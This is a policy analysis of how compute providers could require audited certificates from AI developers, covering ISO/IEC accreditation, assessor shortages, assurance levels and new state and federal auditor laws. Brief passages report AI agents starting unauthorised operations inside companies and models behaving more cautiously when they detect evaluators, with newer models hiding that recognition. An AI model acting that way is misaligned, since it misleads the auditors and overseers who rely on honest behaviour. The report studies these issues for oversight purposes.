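Outside the US government, many certification schemes follow standards published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO and IEC write these standards but leave certification to other bodies.

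ISO/IEC 17011 covers accreditation bodies, such as A2LA or the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. An accreditation body may not offer the services it accredits or consult for the firms it oversees. Before accrediting a certifier, it reads the certifier's procedures, visits its offices and watches its staff conduct real audits. People who took no part in this assessment then decide whether to grant accreditation, which lasts five years at most. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under international agreements, so that a buyer in Japan can trust a certificate issued in Germany.

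The accredited firms follow different standards depending on their work.

| Standard | Type of work | What the result covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection | A particular item, site or service when the inspector examined it | A FedRAMP assessor tests a cloud service |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Management-system certification | How an organisation runs part of its work | An auditor checks how a developer assesses risks |
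| ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certification | A product, process or service that meets stated requirements | A certifier tests a kettle and licenses a safety mark |

A FedRAMP assessor works as an inspection body, so it reports its findings and leaves the decision to FedRAMP. Under the two certification standards, the firm that examines a client also decides whether to certify it, but the people who make that decision can't be the ones who did the examination.

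Certifying a management system takes two visits. At stage 1 the auditors read the client's documents and judge whether the client is ready. At stage 2 they interview staff and check records to see whether they follow the written procedures. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw it. A certifier may not offer advice on management systems at all, which is stricter than FedRAMP's two-year wait.

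### What an AI management-system certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies this approach to AI. To be certified, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, some of which the organisation can leave out with justification.

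ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for firms that audit AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI. Anthropic had announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate six months earlier. Its certifier, Schellman, is also a FedRAMP assessor, so the two schemes use some of the same firms.

Each accreditation body keeps its own list of certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, and there is no official worldwide count. There is no standard price either, because the fee depends largely on how many days the auditors need, which increases with the size of the organisation. The audit usually takes days or weeks, but a company without written procedures may need months to prepare.

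An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that a given model is safe, because the standard sets no maximum level of risk and lets each organisation choose its own. Suppose two developers test whether their models give usable help with biological weapons. One withholds any model that does so in more than 1% of attempts, and the other accepts up to 20%. Both could hold the certificate if they wrote down their limits, ran the tests and had managers review the results.

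The auditors also look at only a sample of the organisation's work, so they might follow one model through the risk procedure and never open the file on another. The audit can't cover models the developer trains afterwards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore forbids a certified company from putting the certifier's mark on a product, or from using it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms.

A management-system audit would still establish some things that a compute provider can't, such as whether anyone at the developer has the authority to stop a training run. A compute scheme would probably combine it with an inspection of the particular model or training run. Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 would come closest to certifying that a model is safe, but it needs agreed product requirements, and nobody has yet written them for advanced AI models.

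### The shortage of assessors in CMMC

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information for the Pentagon. From 10 November 2026, many of them would have needed an outside assessor to certify them at Level 2, the middle of three levels. In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that this would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years.

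In May 2026 the scheme had 103 authorised assessors, according to Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*. Payam Pourkhomami, who runs the technology firm OSIbeyond, estimated that only about 1% of the 100,000 companies that needed a Level 2 certificate had one. A CMMC certificate lasts three years, so the number of companies that can hold a valid one at any time is limited:

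certified companies = assessors × assessments per assessor per year × years of validity

If each of the 103 assessors completed 50 assessments a year, almost one a week, they could certify at most 103 × 50 × 3 = 15,450 companies. The other 85% would have no certificate, however well they protected their data. At the same pace, the scheme would need about 670 assessors to certify every company. The experts Host interviewed thought it needed thousands, which implies that each assessor would complete fewer than 50 assessments a year.

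In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the requirement for outside certificates and began a 60-day review (Wakeman 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). The review's stated aim was to reduce cost and complexity for smaller contractors (Alspach 2026, *CMMC*). Though not the official reason, the shortage of assessors probably contributed, since scarce assessors can charge more and keep clients waiting.

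The suspension was popular with the companies it affected. Over half of the more than 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments supported it, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the programme.

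In the meantime, the Pentagon relies on companies' self-assessments and government-led evaluations. Self-assessment is a poor substitute. In August, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high.

A compute scheme would have far fewer clients, but each assessment would take much longer and need rarer skills. Suppose six developers each start four large training runs a year, and each run takes one team three months to assess. The 24 assessments would keep six teams busy all year. If only three teams were qualified, half the runs would have to wait, and providers would come under pressure to accept the developers' own attestations instead. A scheme could avoid this by starting with the largest runs and adding others as more assessors qualify.

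### The same roles in a compute scheme

The roles in FedRAMP and in certification under ISO/IEC 42001 mostly have a clear counterpart in a compute scheme.

| Role | FedRAMP | ISO/IEC 42001 | Compute scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the requirements | NIST and FedRAMP | ISO and IEC | A scheme owner, still to be chosen |
| Accredits the assessors | A2LA, with recognition by FedRAMP | An accreditation body that follows ISO/IEC 17011 | An accreditation body with no stake in developers or providers |
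| Provides the evidence | Cloud company | Organisation that develops or uses AI | Developer |
| Examines the evidence | Independent assessment service | Auditors from the certifier | Assessor |
| Grants the certificate | FedRAMP | Certifier | Certifier |
| Relies on the certificate | Federal agency | Customers and others who deal with the organisation | Compute provider |
| Acts on the certificate | Agency authorises its own use | Customer decides whether to buy | Provider releases or withholds chips |

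FedRAMP fits the compute case badly in two respects. First, the party relying on the certificate is a buyer, whereas a compute provider is a seller. An agency that accepts a worthless certificate puts its own data at risk, so it has a reason to want strict assessments, while a provider that accepts one still gets paid for the chips. GCC High shows that even a buyer may tolerate a weak assessment of a product it depends on. A seller would have less reason to object from the start, so a compute scheme needs some outside check on how providers use certificates.

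AI safety lacks the settled controls that FedRAMP assessors work from. Those controls come from a NIST catalogue first published in 2005 and revised five times since, and assessors broadly agree on how to check a firewall or a login system. They don't agree nearly as much on how to test whether a model could help with biological weapons, or on what result should stop a training run. Two competent assessors could examine the same developer and reach opposite conclusions, and an accreditation body would struggle to tell which had done the job badly. A compute scheme could borrow many of NIST's controls for protecting model weights almost unchanged, but it would have to develop its own requirements for dangerous abilities.

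## Deciding what the certificate covers and how much checking stands behind it

A scheme owner that writes requirements for AI developers has to decide what its certificate will cover, from a whole company to a single training run, and how thoroughly the assessor must check it. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire external auditors have left both questions open. Desai (2026) warned in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, but the warning is sound.

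### Four things a certificate could cover

A certificate for a single training run most directly helps a provider decide whether to supply, say, 60,000 chips for that run. The assessor can check the run's size, which tests the developer has scheduled and who can stop it. But a developer that starts four large runs a year would need four assessments, and much of each would repeat the last because the same people guard the weights and the same managers read the test results.

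The security of one data centre is easier to inspect. An assessor can visit the building, test the doors and examine the network, and the result holds for every run at that site. But much of what the assessor inspects would belong to the provider, so the provider would be relying on a certificate that partly covers its own security. The certificate also would not cover any weights that the developer copies to its own offices.

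A certificate for safety procedures covers how the developer makes decisions, such as what to do after a bad test result. Procedures change slowly, so one certificate can serve several runs. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it wouldn't show that the developer followed the procedures in the run the provider cares about.

The broadest certificate would cover the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with more than 40 authors, argues for this scope to avoid "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part of a company correctly and then draws the wrong conclusion about the rest. For example, an auditor might approve the best-known product and never hear of an internal model with wider permissions. The developer might relax a filter a week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still do harm when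 other software lets it carry out a long series of actions. Or the company might protect its public service well but its weights badly.

Company-level assessment is possible, at least for a single kind of risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the company used and monitored those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made those operations hard to shut down.

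A certification scheme would have to be much stricter than the pilot. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant to its conclusions. METR also needed to stay on good terms with the companies.

### A company certificate with a supplement for each run

A provider has to decide whether to supply compute before training begins, when there is no new model to examine. A company certificate gives it most of what an assessor can know by then, but a certificate from March can't cover the details of a run planned in September. A short supplement could record the run's planned size and location, the tests the developer will perform and when, who can stop the run, and any important changes since the company assessment.

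This division follows the timetable that Brundage and colleagues recommend. They want a deep assessment once or twice a year for slow-changing things such as governance and security, and a separate review for events such as a new training run. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as a deployed model's settings.

The supplement would also ease the shortage of assessors. Assessing all 24 yearly runs of six developers in full would keep six teams busy, at 312 team-weeks a year. Suppose instead that a company assessment takes 13 weeks once a year and each supplement takes two:

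6 × 13 + 24 × 2 = 126 team-weeks

Three teams could manage that. Even if the company assessment took 26 weeks because it covered more ground, the total would be 204 team-weeks, which would take about four teams.

The saving disappears if every run differs greatly from the last. A developer that moves to a new data centre and trains with ten times as much compute needs more than a two-week update. The scheme owner would have to say in advance which changes require a new company assessment. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large such a change must be.

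### A fact at a date or an opinion about a period

Suppose an assessor finds on 1 June that 12 people can read the model weights. This takes little work to establish, but it describes only that date, and the developer might have removed access for 200 other people the day before. The assessor would notice this only by going through several months of access records, which would also support an opinion about how well the access controls worked over that period.

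Accountants already make this distinction in SOC 2 reports, which describe how a company protects its customers' data. A Type I report covers whether the safeguards were well designed on one day, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over months. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to ask AI developers for any Type II report and to check that it covers the systems used for training.

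An auditor needs a record of past operation to give an opinion about a period, and a new developer or procedure doesn't have one. Stan reported that the companies in the White House accord have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, a month after their deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor who starts in December could read the plans but would have no record of how the new standards work in practice.

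Both kinds of statement also go out of date. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events up to 15 July. The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now felt long.

One remedy is to attach conditions. In a report that METR (2025) reviewed, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low, and that this conclusion also held for future models within a stated scope. A compute certificate needs such conditions because it always concerns a run that hasn't happened yet. A provider should want an opinion on security and procedures that covers about the previous six months, but an opinion on the training plan can only confirm what the plan was on a given date.

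### Which claims an outsider can judge

Some claims about a developer are much easier to check than others.

| Claim | How well an outsider can judge it today | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few named employees can copy the weights | Well | Six months of access logs, compared with the staff list, and the assessor's own attempt to copy a file |
| The developer has a procedure for bad test results and follows it | Fairly well | Records of a past decision, compared with interviews of the people who made it |
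| The developer's tests would reveal dangerous abilities | Experts disagree | The assessor's own tests of the same model with its safeguards switched off |
| The next model will not have dangerous abilities | Poorly | Results from earlier or smaller models and a forecast based on them |

Security can be checked best because assessors can borrow methods from ordinary computer security. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, for instance, auditors check that developers digitally sign their weights, which would expose tampering. They also compare the developer's list of models with its training logs to find any missing from the list. Such checks can show that the safeguards exist and work against ordinary intruders, but not that they would stop a state-backed hacking group.

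Procedures are harder to check because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, documents show how a company intends to work, which may differ from what it does under pressure. An assessor can follow one bad test result from the person who found it to the manager who decided what to do. If the developer has never had a bad result, the assessor can only watch a rehearsal. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

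Experts disagree more about tests for dangerous abilities, and they can disagree about what a test shows even when they agree about the danger. For example, a test of what a model knows about viruses may measure general microbiology and reveal little about whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey with a small sample, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of newer evidence, including its own test results. A certifier in METR's place would have had to decide whether to certify a conclusion it agreed with but the developer had supported poorly.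 The scheme's rules should settle this beforehand, and the safer rule is to refuse certification until the developer supplies better evidence.

Providers would most like predictions about models that haven't been trained yet, but these are the least reliable. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck observes that judging whether a developer is ready for future risks requires assumptions about the future, which are much more contentious than a judgment of present risk. METR's pilot report predicted that unauthorised AI operations would become substantially harder to shut down within months, but a provider can't use this to decide about a particular run.

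A scheme can avoid part of this problem by certifying a commitment instead of a prediction. The developer might promise to test the model after a fifth of the planned training, and to pause if it gives usable help with biological weapons in more than 1% of attempts. Although nobody knows in advance what the test will find, an assessor can check that the test exists, that a named person has the authority to pause the run, and that the developer has kept similar promises before.

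### The proposal for graded audits

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors do both with deep and secure access to unpublished information. The definition uses "frontier" to mean general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best.

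The proposal covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. A compute scheme could reasonably leave out the social harms at first, since they depend heavily on how a company later offers its model to the public.

Few agreed standards exist, so auditors would often have to check a company against its own policies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 similarly lets developers design their own safety practices and has government bodies verify their claims. A compute certificate should therefore state whether the developer met a common limit or only a limit it set for itself.

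For a compute scheme, the most useful part of the proposal is its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Higher levels require more access and leave fewer ways for an auditor to be wrong. The costs are very rough estimates, and the last column gives the proposal's expectations as of January 2026.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it could still miss | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
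| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with the option to switch off safety filters; some documents and interviews | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of training logs; compute records; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
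| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

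An AAL-1 auditor mostly relies on what the company says about anything outside the model. An auditor might conclude that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at this level.

At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one the company deployed. The auditor can detect carelessness or a company that reports only its most flattering results, but still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it.

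AAL-3 requires little of that trust. Auditors review major decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company pays them. AAL-4 is for situations where the parties expect cheating, such as an agreement between the United States and China. Its methods include taking sample chips apart to look for tampering and paying rewards to employees who report hidden compute.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A customer that wants 60,000 chips will usually be among the most advanced, so AAL-2 is the sensible target for a compute condition. The provider would learn little from AAL-1 about security or procedures beyond what the developer already attests. The price of an audit shouldn't be an obstacle. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 60,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $259 million, and a $1 million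 audit would add about 0.4%.

Compute providers' bills could also reveal a hidden training run that an AAL-2 auditor might miss. If the developer accounts for 20 million chip-hours but was billed for 50 million, the auditor knows to ask about the other 30 million. This only works for rented chips, and only if every provider the developer uses takes part.

Access has improved since January. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's in October, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. This may exceed what AAL-2 requires in some respects, but AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors and settled methods, which take longer to arrange than access.

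Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in the demand for audits. Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the proposal mixes up two jobs, producing facts and analysing evidence. A security tester who tries to steal the weights produces a fact, but somebody else may be better at judging whether all the facts together support the developer's argument. Most of those facts will probably come from the developer. A scheme can address this by using different specialists for the two jobs and recording on the certificate who supplied which evidence.

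### Whether the tests are good enough to certify against

Some critics think the science of testing AI is too weak to support any certificate. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

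An assessor might also see better behaviour from a model than the public does. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when they appeared to be talking to employees of an AI company, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer reveal this, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

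These are good reasons not to certify that a model is safe, but much weaker reasons not to certify access controls or a procedure the developer has followed for six months. For dangerous abilities, the certificate can cover a smaller claim, such as that the developer ran the tests it described and reported all the results. It can also list what remains unknown.

A list of limits helps only if the provider acts on it. Desai warns that customers may mistake a narrow assessment for a broad endorsement, and wants reports to show what the assessor examined and what it left out. Financial auditors have had this problem for decades, because much of the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud. A provider with $259 million of revenue at stake also has a financial reason to overlook the limits listed in a certificate.

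The scheme owner should therefore decide in advance which omissions make a certificate unusable for a compute condition. The reason for an omission also matters, since an assessor may skip a data centre because the run won't use it or because the developer refused entry. Where a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst, which a certifier can do by withholding the certificate.

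### A model scope statement

A fictional developer, Example Labs, wants to rent 60,000 chips starting 1 September 2027. The provider would receive a statement like this one with the certificate.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer and run | Example Labs, run B: at most 60,000 chips for 90 days and 1.6 × 10^26 operations |
| Examined over a period | Access to model weights, and decisions after dangerous-ability tests, from 1 January to 30 June 2027 |
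| Examined at a date | Training and testing plan for run B, and changes at the company since 30 June, as of 15 August 2027 |
| Evidence the assessor produced | Attempts to copy weights; repeats of one in five biological weapons tests; 25 staff interviews |
| Evidence the developer supplied | Access logs; list of all models; total compute use, which the assessor compared with providers' bills |
| Excluded | Social harms (outside the scheme); the company's second data centre (run B will not use it); no refusals of access |
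| Assurance level | AAL-2 for security and procedures; AAL-1 for dangerous-ability tests |
| Finding | Example Labs meets the scheme's requirements and has committed to test the model after one-fifth of the planned training |
| No opinion on | Resistance to state-backed hackers; whether the tests would reveal every dangerous ability; what the finished model will be able to do |
| Expiry | Run supplement: end of run B or 31 December 2027, whichever comes first. Company certificate: 31 July 2028 |

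## Setting the qualifications for assessors

The assessor of the fictional Example Labs tried to copy model weights, reran tests of whether a model would help with biological weapons, and interviewed 25 members of staff. Hardly any organisation can do all three tasks well. An accreditation body has to decide which skills to test and whether one firm must have them all.

American lawmakers started to deal with these questions in 2026, when California and Illinois passed laws on AI auditors, Virginia ordered a study, and two members of Congress drafted a federal licensing system. But California's criteria for a competent assessor may not appear until January 2028, a year after the six companies in the White House accord are due to have hired their auditors.

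### What an accreditor should test

| Qualification | How an accreditation body could test it | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with frontier models | Give the applicant a model with planted flaws and count how many it finds | The assessor calls a model harmless because it failed to draw out a dangerous ability |
| Audit method | Watch a real assessment, then see whether a second team reaches the same findings from the notes | The assessor interviews only the employees the developer suggests |
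| Security | Try to break into the applicant's systems, and check staff backgrounds and foreign ownership | A thief steals the developer's secrets from the assessor |
| Staff numbers | Compare the specialists available with the assessments promised | The work stops when the only biologist resigns |
| Freedom from conflicts | Examine the income, shares and past jobs of the firm and each team member | An assessor with shares in one developer examines its rival |

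A test with planted flaws has to be fairly long to separate good assessors from weak ones reliably. Suppose a good assessor has an 80% chance of finding each flaw and a weak one has a 50% chance, and that finding one flaw doesn't help with the next. If the model has 10 flaws and the pass mark is seven, the good assessor passes 88% of the time and the weak one 17%. With 20 flaws and a pass mark of 14, the figures are 91% and 6%. The accreditation body would also have to replace the flaws often, because applicants talk to each other and models change.

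Most of the work doesn't require a government security clearance. Access logs and interview notes are commercial secrets, which an assessor can protect with background checks and isolated computers. Assessors need clearance for tests that use classified information, such as the NSA's benchmark of hacking ability. In the United States, a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor anyone seeking clearance, and applicants normally have to be citizens, which many AI specialists aren't. It would be better to require clearance only of the one or two people who handle classified tests, or to leave those tests to the government.

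The number of staff an assessor needs depends on how much work it accepts. At the pace assumed earlier, three teams could serve six developers. If each team had two people for each of weight security, biology, hacking and audit work, the whole scheme would need only 24 specialists. The accreditation body should still ask who would replace each of them, since a team that loses both biologists can't finish its assessment.

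Conflicts of interest can be hard to spot. An engineer who used to work for OpenAI and still owns its shares would gain if her bad finding delayed Anthropic's next model, though she may seem independent because Anthropic has never paid her. A compute scheme also has to consider assessors' ties to the provider. An assessor that earns much of its income from examining Amazon's cloud services may hesitate to refuse a certificate to a developer whose business Amazon wants.

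### Model evaluators and audit firms

People with these skills mostly work in two kinds of organisation. Model evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, study what AI models can do and how they behave under unusual conditions. Professional audit firms, such as Schellman, examine how companies control their work and whether the records support what managers claim. Desai argues that a full assessment needs both kinds of expertise, and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

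Audit firms and model evaluators would probably make different mistakes. An audit firm might confirm that a developer ran all 40 of its planned biology tests without noticing that the tests were too easy. A model evaluator might write better tests but accept the developer's list of models without comparing it with the training logs.

A joint team could cover both jobs if it divided them clearly. The audit firm would agree on the scope with the developer, choose whom to interview, trace past decisions and keep the record of evidence. The evaluator would repeat the tests for dangerous abilities and judge whether they were hard enough, and security testers would try to copy the weights. The certifier would then have people who took no part in the examination decide on the findings.

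The team also needs a rule for disagreements. If the evaluator thinks the biology tests are inadequate and the audit firm wants to report that the developer followed its procedures, both may be right. The report should include both findings, and the audit firm shouldn't be able to remove the evaluator's finding even though it signs the report and manages the client relationship.

A related arrangement already exists for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Desai describes a joint offering from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the company AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination of a company's safeguards with quarterly technical tests of its agents. A compute scheme would need more, because a SOC 2 examination and a test of a finished agent reveal little about a training run that hasn't started.

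### California's voluntary designation

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates the official title of independent verification organization (IVO). GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which makes the Government Operations Agency responsible for choosing IVOs. The agency oversees state departments such as technology and purchasing.

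An applicant has to submit its qualifications and the tests and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts and manages its conflicts of interest. An IVO can't depend on the developer for its operations or management, and its fee can't depend on its findings. The law doesn't require a minimum number of staff or a security clearance, though the agency could add such criteria. The agency must consider lapses in cybersecurity when deciding whether to suspend an IVO.

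The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, the criteria and the procedures for removing an IVO. The first IVOs may therefore appear after that date. Before then, the agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are useful, but they will also help decide who is fit to examine their employers.

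SB 813 is voluntary and states that no one has to hire an IVO to develop or operate an AI system in California. That provision doesn't restrict what a private company may ask for in a contract, so a compute provider could still insist that only a designated IVO assess its customers.

The designation would only partly help a compute provider, because its criteria concern an applicant's work on a system "in operation" and the provider needs a judgment before training begins. A scheme owner would have to check separately that an IVO can examine a training plan.

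SB 813 also doesn't create a certificate for developers. An early version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let approved private bodies grant and withdraw certification of AI models, and certification would have given developers some legal protection. Lawmakers removed all of these provisions. An IVO designation now resembles accreditation, and someone else would have to set the pass mark and issue a compute certificate.

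### California's compulsory register

The second law, AB 1405, is stricter about who may work as an auditor but has looser requirements for their ability. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), such an audit covers the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

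To register, an auditor submits its contact details, a description of its services of up to 500 words, its standard procedure and any accreditations it holds. It also pays an annual fee. It must make sure that the people on each audit "collectively possess" the necessary skills, which allows for a joint team. However, the law doesn't require the agency to test those skills before issuing a registration number.

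The rules on independence are more detailed:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
- It may not audit its own work, such as a safety procedure it designed for the developer.
- It may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
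- The people on an audit may not seek or negotiate a job with the developer while they are taking part.

Earlier versions of the last rule barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final text, an auditor could finish a lenient audit and apply for a job with the developer days later. A compute scheme should restore the 12-month wait.

The law makes an exception for licensed accountants, whom it treats as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards are long established and require competence, but they weren't written for testing whether a model can help build a weapon. In a compute scheme, accounting firms should have to pass the same practical test as other assessors.

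AB 1405 would still help a provider. Every audit report must describe what the auditor didn't assess and where it lacked evidence or access. The report goes to the developer, so the provider would have to ask the developer for that part. Members of the public can report misconduct by auditors, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency can remove an offending auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond.

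The law may not cover an assessor working for a compute scheme, because an assessment against a purely private standard might fall outside the definition. But another California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an assessor that checks whether a developer follows its framework would probably have to register.

Even a register that tests so little is expensive to run. The agency estimated that a version from July 2025 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals FedRAMP's annual budget.

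### Compulsory audits in Illinois and a study in Virginia

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York have similar laws on transparency and safety but don't require this audit.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says the audits don't begin until 1 January 2028. California's deadline for its IVO criteria is also 1 January 2028, so a developer preparing for its first Illinois audit may have to choose an auditor before California has designated any.

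Of the new state laws, Illinois's SB 315 is the most useful to compute providers. It regulates access to the audit results and their publication, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and commented on the bill's wording. A provider could ask every large developer for its latest audit without making the developer pay for a new one.

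However, an audit of compliance with SB 315 does not assess a planned training run. The law requires developers to write and follow their own safety frameworks, so a developer could comply by following a lenient one. The provider would also need to supplement the audit for each run and decide which auditors to trust.

Virginia has not yet decided whether to license assessors. In HB 797, the General Assembly told its Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study a framework for independent verification organizations. If the commission recommends one, it must also evaluate whether licensing is feasible and whether a state agency could run it. The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended. Until a bill passes, compute providers cannot rely on a Virginia license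 to show that an assessor is qualified.

### A federal licence

The strictest proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would have CAISI, the federal AI standards centre, license IVOs. It is a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, dated 2 June 2026, and has no legal force.

The draft would require audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with related companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Within a year of the law's passage, each developer would have to retain a licensed IVO, which would report every six months. The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it refused.

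An IVO would need to show that it is independent of the AI industry, not just of the developer it examines. This requirement would disqualify an engineer who owns OpenAI shares from assessing Anthropic. It might also disqualify an audit firm that earns most of its income from AI companies, even though developers are expected to hire IVOs under the draft. CAISI's regulations would have to set a limit on an IVO's income from AI companies.

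CAISI would also have to find that the applicant's methods are good enough to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The draft defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is an odd judgment to ask of an assessor. Suppose a model would speed up the search for new medicines but might also help someone make a virus that kills thousands. A biologist can estimate how much the model would help someone make the virus, and an auditor can check the developer's safeguards, but neither is trained to judge whether the medicines justify the risk. A compute scheme should leave that judgment to the scheme owner, which can set a limit in advance.

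CAISI would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models that the IVO had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, or if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete. The rule on obsolete methods is sensible because a test that was hard in 2026 may be useless two years later. But the rule on unsafe models may deter good assessors, since even a careful one will sometimes miss something.

The draft would also require an IVO to tell CAISI within seven days of learning that an earlier finding no longer held. A compute scheme could copy this rule and have the assessor tell the certifier. Otherwise, an annual certificate could remain valid for months after the assessor knew it was no longer justified.

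A compute provider couldn't look up the result, because the reports would go to CAISI and the draft exempts them from freedom of information requests. The provider could ask the developer for its report or accept proof that the developer had a licensed IVO, though that proof would show only that a competent organization was monitoring the developer.

The system would also be short-lived. If Congress passed the draft on 1 July 2027, developers would have until 1 July 2028 to retain an IVO, and the audit rules would expire on 1 July 2030 unless Congress renewed them. During those three years, states couldn't enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which would probably suspend at least part of the Illinois audit.

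| Measure | Who approves assessors | Independence | What is compulsory | Start | Use to a compute provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No operational or management dependence on the developer; no fee tied to the result | Nothing for developers | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Could require a designated IVO by contract |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency registers them | No impairing ties; no auditing of one's own work | Registration, for anyone who audits compliance with state law | 1 January 2029 | Could exclude unregistered auditors; learns little about skill |
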